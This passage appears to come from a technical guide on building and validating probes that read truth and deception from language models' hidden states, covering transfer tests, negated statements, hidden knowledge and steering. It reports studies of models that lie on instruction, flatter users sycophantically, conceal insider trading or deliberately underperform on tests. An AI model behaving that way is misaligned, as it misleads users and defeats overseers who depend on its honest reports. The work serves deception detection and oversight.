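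### Making the properties disagree

In general, training and test sets should both include cases in which the candidate properties disagree. To separate truth from the model's own judgement, the builder should collect equal numbers of correct answers the model endorses, correct answers it rejects, incorrect answers it endorses and incorrect answers it rejects. A head that scores only endorsement then has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting correct answers. Balancing alone did not fix Lu's differences of means, so the builder should also use a method that can cancel overlapping features, such as logistic regression. The test report should give the AUROC on the conflict cases separately.

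Conflict cases can be scarce. If two properties agree on a share *p* of the examples and the test needs at least *n* disagreements, a random sample must contain about

*N* = *n* / (1 − *p*)

examples. Jayabahu uses 25 disagreements as a minimum, which takes 500 examples at 95% agreement and 2,500 at 99%. If the properties always agree, no sample is large enough, and the researcher has to construct the conflicts, as the rival does in the game. A user who states a mistaken belief can create a similar conflict, because a sycophantic answer is then expected but false.

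Conflict cases are also more likely to be mislabelled. Suppose 1,000 answers split in the same proportions as the 100 in the first table, with 450 correct and endorsed and 50 wrong and endorsed. If the grader marks 5% of correct answers as wrong, about 23 of the 450 move into the second group and make up almost a third of it. A head that scored those answers highly would be right, but the test would count it as following the model's judgement. Lu's film questions may include some of these errors, because a character can have more than one actor. The maths answers are easier to grade, and the directions followed the model's judgement there too. The labels of conflict cases are worth checking by hand before drawing conclusions from them.

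Each added conflict rules out only the alternative it was designed for. For example, training on both allies and rivals rules out the expected answer as what the probe detects, but not a retained copy of the prompt. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which developers monitoring a model for deception may not have if they have never caught it deceiving anyone.

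## Testing the head on new subjects, wordings and tasks

A conflict case tests a head against an alternative the builder has already thought of. Testing on a different kind of data can also expose unsuspected shortcuts, because a feature that predicts the label in one dataset may not predict it in another. In published tests, truth probes usually transfer well to new subjects. They transfer less reliably to new wordings and harder tasks, and least reliably to situations that give the model a reason to produce false statements.

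### Building a transfer test

Suppose a builder trains a probe on plain statements about which country a city is in. Before the test, the builder should fix the probe's weights, the token and layer it reads, and its cut-off, then change one thing at a time.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New facts only | "The city of Lima is in Peru" |
| Negation | "The city of Lima is not in Chile" |
| New subject | "The Spanish word 'perro' means 'dog'" |
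| New task | "18 + 25 = 43" |
| New instruction | The Lima statement after "Is the following correct?" |

The score on new facts is the baseline for the other tests. Each fact and its negation must stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a probe that has memorized "Lima is in Peru" as true may also score "Lima is not in Peru" as true, which makes transfer look worse than it is. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) splits its lie-detection data by statement, then tests the fitted probes on other kinds of lie.

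The builder should report accuracy at the old cut-off as well as AUROC, because a new format can shift every score without changing the ranking.

### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported an influential failure of truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained small neural networks on LLaMA 30B's hidden states, using Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements. They tested the networks on a subject left out of the training data, then on negated statements about that subject, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The table gives the range of accuracy over three late layers.

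| Subject | Plain | Negated | Negated, after training on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so 37% is worse than guessing. The heads may have learned which words go together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without a "not". For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added plain statements on the tested subject and negated statements on the other subject to the training data. Memorizing the plain statements could have lowered those scores, but it cannot explain the scores in the middle column.

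Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replied that the inconsistency comes from weaker models, not the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on negated versions. The probes beat chance on no subjects for Llama 2 7B, four each for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe made little difference on the more capable models.

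This supports their explanation, although any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a low bar. The training and test statements also covered the same facts, so memorization could have caused some of the failures.

### Why the layer matters

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had proposed an explanation for the negation failure in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They argued that truth affects the hidden state along two directions, one of which reverses when a sentence contains "not". Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write this model in a form equivalent to

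*h* = *μ* + *τg* + *τpq*

Here *μ* is the average hidden state for the subject, *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for plain sentences and −1 for negated ones. The vector *g* is the general truth direction, and *q* is the direction whose effect reverses in negated sentences.

Among plain sentences, the mean for true statements minus the mean for false ones is 2(*g* + *q*). Among negated ones it is 2(*g* − *q*). A difference-of-means probe trained on plain sentences therefore has weights 2(*g* + *q*), and the average score gap between true and false negated sentences is

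4(*g* + *q*) · (*g* − *q*) = 4(|*g*|² − |*q*|²)

If *q* is longer than *g*, the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on them. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier that accounts for this effect reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

The balance between the general and reversing directions changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on new ones. But at layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements backwards, with an AUROC near zero. They ranked them correctly only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance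 and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. If these shares reflect the squared lengths of *q* and *g*, the formula predicts the switch from backwards to correct ranking.

Bao and colleagues probed layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, so a probe on a later layer might have passed for more than four subjects. The choice of layer is less likely to explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their older backbone or more flexible heads may be responsible instead.

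The score on plain statements would not have revealed the problem, since it was already nearly perfect at layer 4. Choosing the layer using both plain and negated statements is safer. Some methods also train on such reversals. Bhandari and colleagues' four-class heads use an appended "False", and sAwMIL uses negated statements.

### Harder tasks and new instructions

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. At layer 25, the probe trained on single city facts transferred well to sentences that joined two facts with "and", but it did badly on claims about how many cities in a list are in a country, such as exactly two of five being in Germany. A probe trained on such claims reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, while one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. A model can check a list of two by checking each city separately. Performance fell once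 lists had three cities, which suggests that counting is the difficulty, though longer lists also make the sentences longer.

Transfer was also limited in arithmetic. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. But a probe trained on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on the city facts, including the negated and combined ones, so transfer is not always better between more similar subjects.

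Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Putting five worked examples in the prompt usually helped, and getting three of the five wrong made almost no difference.

Changing the instruction can affect a probe more than changing the subject. When Poulis and colleagues put a question about correctness before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the probe directions for simple city facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the added text. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when tested with it. But differently worded questions gave similar directions, and removing "Answer" made the directions resemble the originals again. The text just before the probed token seems to matter a lot, so builders should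 train the head in the prompt format they will use.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between ten datasets. Five contain true and false statements, one each for definitions, empirical facts, logic, works of fiction and ethical judgements. Three come from earlier studies of models that lie in a role-play, conceal insider trading, or deliberately do badly on a test. The other two separate honesty from factual truth.

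In the sycophancy dataset, the model first answers a science or mathematics question on its own. A user who claims to be an expert then asks the same question and proposes an answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the reply counts as a lie. In the matching honest case, the user proposes the model's original answer and the model keeps it. Llama 3.3 70B switched in 8.5% of cases.

In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counts as a lie because it violates the request, and a false one counts as honest.

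Ying and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four; the probe for definitions, for instance, scored 0.99 on empirical facts. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe by how well the probes transferred among these datasets, so the transfer scores may be slightly too high.

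The same probes transferred to only some of the three earlier lying datasets and scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. When the training and test data were swapped, a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitions, and one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

The 0.28 is partly a result of the labels, because true statements are marked as lies in the expectation-inverted training data. Reversing the sign of every weight would give a score of 0.72 for factual truth, so the probe had learned something related to the facts. The 0.55 is harder to interpret because the factual probes did not consistently follow either the facts or the user's expectation. With these labels, a probe that followed only the facts would score near zero, and one that followed the user's expectation would score near one.

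Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit) from a measure of similarity that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

similarity = (*w*₁ · Σ*w*₂) / √((*w*₁ · Σ*w*₁)(*w*₂ · Σ*w*₂))

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. It is unsurprising that a probe transfers well when its scores correlate with those of an accurate probe. The useful finding is that the ordinary angle between weight vectors predicted transfer much less well (*R*² = 0.56). Two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still give similar scores, because the hidden states hardly vary in most directions. The perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence of a change than the drop in accuracy.

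### What instruction tuning changes

Ying and colleagues then compared chat models with their base models, the versions before instruction tuning. They trained probes on four kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but 0.62 for the 70B chat model and 0.59 for the 8B chat model. Post-training seems to have made sycophantic lying less similar to the other kinds of falsehood, at least as linear probes measure it.

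They suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the experiment shows only that the two occur together. In two Qwen models, the probe directions moved apart in this way only when the L2 penalty was much stronger, so the finding also depends on how the probe is fitted.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found much less change for plain facts. They trained difference-of-means probes on five subjects and tested them on a sixth. Probes trained on the base Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on the instruction-tuned model's hidden states as probes trained on the tuned model itself.

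| Test subject | Tuned model's probe | Base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translation | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Assorted facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The two studies are compatible, because instruction tuning can preserve the direction that separates plain truths from falsehoods while changing how that direction relates to pleasing a user. But Du and colleagues prompted the model to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the probes used the hidden state just before that answer. The probes may therefore have detected the upcoming word, which instruction tuning was unlikely to change.

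### Instructions to deceive

Long and colleagues told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively. Llama 3.1 8B judged 97% of plain statements correctly when told to be honest, but 10% when told to answer incorrectly. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active under each instruction. The deceptive instruction changed the features most around layers 10 to 16, while the honest and neutral instructions gave similar features throughout. Builders often attach probes to this model at layers in that range.

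They also trained separate probes for each instruction to predict the answer that the model had been told to give. These probes worked well under all three instructions, and Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives deception. But under the deceptive instruction, as with Jayabahu's rivals, a probe for the expected answer is a probe for the truth with its sign reversed, so the result does not show that the signal keeps the same direction. Testing that would require applying the probe trained under the honest instruction, unchanged, to the deceptive case, as Jayabahu did with the ally-trained probes.

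### One direction or several

The main argument for a general truth direction is that training on many datasets at once improves transfer. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks and held out three of the tasks (eight datasets) for testing. They trained logistic-regression probes on the outputs of selected attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat.

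| Training data | Accuracy on the eight test datasets |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions | 54.4% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% |
| The same, plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% |

The first probe was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples, so testing it only on TruthfulQA would have been badly misleading. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

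An accuracy of 69% on unfamiliar tasks is evidence that the tasks share some feature, although asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 65%. That feature could be GPT-4 Turbo's writing style rather than truth, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote convincing false answers for many of the datasets.

Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all their datasets. It did well on every one, including both kinds of lie that the factual probes had failed to detect. They take this as proof that a general direction exists. One does exist in the sense that a single set of weights works on all the datasets, but those weights may just combine several unrelated directions.

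A linear probe can separate true from false in several tasks even if they share no truth direction. Suppose truth changes the first coordinate of a hidden state in one task, the second in another and the third in a third. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) works on the first two tasks but fails on the third. With thousands of dimensions, a probe has plenty of room to combine separate directions for ten datasets. Leaving a whole task out of training, as Liu and colleagues did, is therefore a more demanding test.

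Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be a combination of this kind. They hypothesize that directions of every degree of generality coexist. To test this, they repeatedly trained probes on groups of datasets and removed the resulting directions. The remaining directions were often accurate on one dataset and near chance on the others. In another test, they erased all the linear information about one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data but no longer transferred to some of the other datasets, so the overlap between tasks is uneven.

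They also moved Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity along these directions as it answered factual questions. On average, most of the specific directions slightly raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, and the general direction slightly lowered it.

The evidence supports a direction shared by many plain factual statements, at least in the middle layers of capable models, but not a single direction that also covers counting, multi-step arithmetic and lies told to please a user. A head trained on facts should be tested separately on these cases before it is used for them.

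### Reading a failed transfer

A failed transfer shows that the head is unreliable on the new data. To find out why, the builder should train a second head on labelled examples of the new kind and compare the two heads' AUROCs.

| Original head | Newly trained head | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | High | The label is readable, but mostly through features that the original head does not use |
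| Well below 0.5 | High | The original head uses a feature whose relation to the label has reversed |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The information is missing, not linear or in another token, or the labels are wrong |

The first two rows do not rule out a general representation of truth in the model, because the original training data may not have been varied enough to find it. Successful transfer does not prove that the model has one either, since both datasets may contain the same shortcut.

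A lower score can also mean that the new data are less informative. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares a probe's score with a floor, the score achievable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the whole input. In small models trained to combine the results of several studies, a change in the data lowered a probe's *R*² from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still covered about four fifths of the distance from floor to ceiling, so the model's hidden states had lost little of the available information.

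When a head is tested on lies, the new labels may not match what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to lie for research do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If such a model has come to believe its false statements, a detector that finds no lie may be right.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained models to lie and made sure they could check what those models believed. Their detectors had worked on models that were only told to lie, and had improved with model capability across 31 models. On the models trained to lie, every detector that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse. Because they had checked the models' beliefs, this drop is better evidence that the detectors really failed to transfer.

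## Comparing the head with what the model says and does

A developer who can see a model's token probabilities may not need a head, because those probabilities may already separate right answers from wrong ones. If they do, a high AUROC from a head on the hidden states is not evidence that the model knows more than its output shows. Even when a head separates the answers better than the token probabilities do, the model may not use the information the head detects.

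### Defining hidden knowledge

To find out whether the hidden states contain more knowledge than the output, researchers have to measure both in the same way. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, do this by defining knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For one question, the method's result is

*K* = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

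*K* is the within-question AUROC, except that a tie counts as zero instead of half. An external method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal method may use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions were about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and a language model graded the answers. When the samples did not include the reference answer, the researchers added it by hand.

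One study compared a linear probe on the hidden state for the question and answer with three external methods: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The probe was trained on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, to control for difficulty.

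One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
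| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. P(True) ranks five of them correctly, ties on one and gets two wrong. The probe ranks all eight correctly. It gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right, but this doesn't lower *K*, which measures the order of the scores and not their calibration.

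The probe had the highest average *K* for every model on every kind of question. Its *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5), but the gap ranged from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, so models can often identify correct answers that they are unlikely to generate. Comparing a head only with the probability of generating an answer therefore exaggerates how much knowledge is hidden.

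### Right answers that the model never gave

Gekhman and colleagues found that all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also give that answer a probability below 1%. The eight-sample rule of Aijaz and colleagues would classify all of these facts as unknown to the model.

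The 9% is more surprising if the reference answer had to beat many different wrong answers. The Volvo question had only four, so a random score would rank both right answers above them once in 15 tries. A question about an obscure person's spouse probably produces far more wrong answers, so luck is an unlikely explanation there.

The right answers in the training data came from always choosing the most probable next token, and the wrong ones from sampling with high randomness. The probe may also, then, have partly learned to tell ordinary-looking answers from odd ones. A reference answer taken from a database looks ordinary, so it could score highly for that reason. This can't be the whole explanation, since the probe gave a very low score to "BMW", by far Gemma's most probable answer to the Volvo question.

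A probe is also trained on labelled examples, while the model's output usually isn't. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters by fine-tuning GPT2-XL, an early language model, on correct question–answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual claims, but the probe was still 1.7 points better on yes–no questions.

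They also examined cases in which the probe and the output disagreed. On two of their three datasets, the probe and the output were rarely both confident in these cases, and much of the probe's advantage came from better-calibrated probabilities. The output also contained information that the probe missed, even when the probe was more accurate on average. On science questions, the answers of another early model, GPT-J, were 84.1% accurate and its probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%.

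### A model that always answers YES

If a model gives the same answer to every question, its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, whatever information its output scores contain. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* shows how misleading that accuracy can be. Besides the written conclusions discussed earlier, it tests one-word answers, so that the answer's wording cannot reveal the label. In each of 1,200 prompts, the model reads premises and a candidate conclusion and judges whether the conclusion follows. Half the conclusions follow, and the other half are invalid because of a single change in meaning.

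Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, but a linear probe at layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on proof structures that were not in the probe's training data. The model's activations seem to contain information about validity that its answers don't reflect.

The next step is to check the model's logits. The logit margin is

*m* = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = *u* · *h*

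where *h* is the final hidden state after rescaling and *u* is the difference between the output layer's weight vectors for the two tokens. The margin is therefore a linear score too, but it uses weights that the model already has, so it needs no training. If the model can only choose between the two words and always takes the more probable one, it answers YES whenever *m* is above zero.

Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.0 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.6 and 1.9. All four margins are above the threshold of zero, so the model answers YES every time and is right half the time. But both valid conclusions score above both invalid ones, so the AUROC is 1, and raising the threshold to 2.9 would make every answer right.

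Qwen3-0.6B behaved much like this. Its margin was positive on every prompt and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but it still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Fitting one new threshold on 29 of the 30 proof structures and testing it on the remaining one raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. If the margins in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.887 allows an accuracy of at most about 80%, so the new threshold did about as well as any threshold on the margin could. The probe was 89.8% accurate. About 31 of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe therefore came from a badly placed threshold, and only the other nine required hidden states.

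Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as the new threshold. The average margin moved almost exactly to zero, the ranking changed little, and accuracy rose to about 81%. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margin could achieve.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
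| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the larger models, the probe's lead over the margin almost disappears. The 8B model's answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The margin is still available for those replies.

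The AUROC of 0.964 reflects the plausibility of the conclusions as well as any reasoning from the premises. Many of the altered conclusions were implausible in themselves, so a probe still reached 0.817 when the prompt left out the premises. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This gap is better evidence that the model had worked out something from the premises.

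### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the logit margin with a probe distinguishes three cases.

| Case | Logit margin | Probe | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Good AUROC | Good AUROC | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | Good AUROC | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

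Qwen3-0.6B's verdicts on the logic problems mostly show miscalibration, with a little concealment. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also tests the model on a second task, where it has to verify the final position of an ant that follows a list of moves on a grid. Every false position is the true endpoint of another list, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. The model again always answered YES. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so hardly any information was available. With two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704, which is closer to concealment than anything in the logic problems.

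Some failures don't fit this scheme. When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. The output separated the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the verdicts to the wrong letters, and no threshold can correct that. A builder should therefore check for an AUROC far below 0.5 before deciding that the output lacks the information.

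A shifted threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* depends only on how answers are ranked, and moving a threshold does not change the ranking. Their external methods included P(True), which is close to a logit margin for "True", and the probe still ranked answers better than those methods did.

The two tasks also differ greatly in that the logic prompts contain everything the model needs, while the factual questions require recall and use the model's own mistakes as wrong answers. The logic results come from synthetic English problems and models of at most eight billion weights, so they do not show that the output contains nearly all the information in other settings. However, they show that comparing a probe's score with the model's accuracy is not enough to establish hidden knowledge. A fair comparison also includes the logit margin and accuracy with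 a fitted threshold.

### How a stronger baseline changed one result

Results depend heavily on the choice of output baseline, as the paper by Armstrong and colleagues shows. In the first version, from October 2026, they argued that models encode far more about correctness than their outputs reveal. They fitted a direction from wrong to right answers on fifty labelled questions. Across five models, its accuracy was up to 32 percentage points higher than the output's on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and 38 to 52 points higher on TruthfulQA.

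In that version, the model's answer was the option whose text had the highest log-probability after the question. This is a weak way to use the output, because a text's probability depends on its length and wording as well as on whether it is right, and the model scores each option without the others in its context. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-2B was correct 44.4% of the time by this method, compared with 66.5% for the direction.

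The current version, which has "Mostly Not" in its title, covers 12 models. It compares the direction with the best results from a baseline in which the model sees all the options labeled with letters and picks a letter. The direction did worse than this baseline except on TruthfulQA. Most of the large internal advantage in the first version therefore came from how that version scored the output. The finding that people building a direction should subtract the states for wrong answers, not those for no answer, does not depend on the baseline.

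TruthfulQA may be a real exception, because a model trained on human text may give a high probability to the misconceptions it tests. But the direction could also be detecting the style of right answers rather than their correctness, since right answers in TruthfulQA often deny the question's premise and fifty examples may be enough to learn that style. Two results in the first version fit either explanation. The direction fitted on ARC-Challenge did not transfer to TruthfulQA, and in two of the three models examined, the directions for the two benchmarks were nearly perpendicular.

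### Why decoding does not show use

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information about the label, but not that later layers use it. For example, a hidden state could have two coordinates that are each 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, with later layers using only the first. A probe with all its weight on the second coordinate would have an AUROC of 1, but changing that coordinate would never change the model's answer.

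Unlike the head's score, the logit margin directly affects the model's choice between the two words. When the margin ranks answers well, information about which answers are correct has reached the output, even if a badly placed threshold keeps it from affecting the answer.

Kazei draws a related distinction between refusal and correctness. The model produces the refusal, so something in its late hidden states must determine whether it refuses. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model can generate an answer without representing whether it is correct. On Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 points over the best predictor based on the prompt, but this gain was within the noise.

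Even a property that a probe detects almost perfectly may have little connection with the model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B separated the answerable questions in the SelfAware dataset from the unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. But the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and, by the post's counts, 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a question was answerable. This is understandable, because many of the unanswerable questions ask for opinions or predictions, which a model can discuss, and the answerable ones include trivia that it may not know.

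Researchers test for use by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Moving it along a direction, as Ying and colleagues did, is called steering. It replaces *h* with

*h* + *αv*

where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the size of the change. Another method, ablation, removes a feature from the hidden state.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied ablation to the truth probe from *Truth is Universal*. They used sparse autoencoders to break the probe into separate features and tested models instructed to tell the truth or to deceive. The features that best matched the probe's weights did not necessarily affect the answers, so the weights alone cannot show what the model uses. They identified substantially more of the features that did affect the answers when they also considered how the features were activated.

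### Moving statements from false to true

In a 2023 steering experiment, Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models two labelled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. This statement is: FALSE", followed by a new statement to label. They then added a truth direction to selected hidden states when the new statement was false, or subtracted it when the statement was true. They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn an average false statement into an average true one.

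Let *D* be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, the effect is

effect = (*D* after the change − *D* before) / (average *D* for true statements − average *D* for false ones)

An effect of 0 means that the change did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labelled true ones. For example, if *D* is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the change raises *D* for false statements to 0.56, the effect is (0.56 + 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.85. The table gives results for the 13-billion-weight model.

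| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City facts and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City facts and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The first two rows show that a direction learned from city facts can change the model's judgement of Spanish translations. This is much stronger evidence of a shared truth feature than classification accuracy. The two methods classified the translations about equally well, yet their directions had very different effects. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel interfering features, so adding those weights to a hidden state changes the interfering features too. The methods were closer on the 70-billion-weight model, at 0.81 and 0.95 for the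 difference of means and 0.61 and 1.00 for logistic regression.

The direction in the third row came from text labelled only as likely or unlikely. Probes trained on that data were poor at classifying true and false statements in general, but steering along the direction still changed many of the answers. Likelihood and truth were closely correlated in the Spanish statements, which may explain part of the effect. Neither a change in answers from steering nor a high AUROC therefore proves that a direction represents truth.

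Later attempts to steer models with correctness probes have been less successful. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights, a difference of means and three small trained adapters. None consistently changed the success rate on new questions. One adapter raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 held-out tasks. These tests were small, so they could have missed a modest effect.

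Jayabahu also steered Gemma in the game with allies and rivals, using the direction that had identified the true bit perfectly. Steering had no effect at small doses. The reward-trained model gave rivals the true answer in none of 1,000 trials at any dose, which limits the possible effect to about 0.3 percentage points. Because this model also never told rivals the truth without steering, the test could detect an increase in truthful answers but not a decrease.

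Steering can fail even when the model uses the information. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, token or steering strength, or a direction that detects the information well but is poor at changing it. In *ChainSearch* (2026), probes on reasoning models predict well above chance, early in the reasoning, whether the final answer will be right. To allow for a poor choice of direction, the paper tries steering both with the probes' weights and with a vector optimized directly to make the model produce the right answer.

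### How a truth direction can arise

Language models learn by predicting text, much of which is false, so it isn't obvious why they would separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A model that detects an error can therefore predict the next words better by assigning a higher probability to further errors. Of the events in a collection of news articles that annotators could classify with certainty, they marked 2.1% as not having happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance.

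They studied the idea with a small artificial language. Each text has four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once a model has memorized the correct attributes, the first pair tells it whether to trust its memory for the second. When there are many possible attributes, this information lowers the average prediction error by

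*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

bits per text. That is a full bit when half the texts are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even this small gain was enough. With *ρ* at 0.99, a one-layer model memorized the attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500.

In the simplest version of the model, attention combines the vectors for the first subject and its stated attribute. If the attribute is the one the model has memorized for that subject, parts of the two vectors cancel and the combined vector is short. Otherwise, they do not cancel and the combined vector is longer. The model then rescales the combined vector to a fixed length, which enlarges everything else in it more when the vector was short. The model therefore predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true statement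 than after a false one. The same rescaling makes true and false texts linearly separable.

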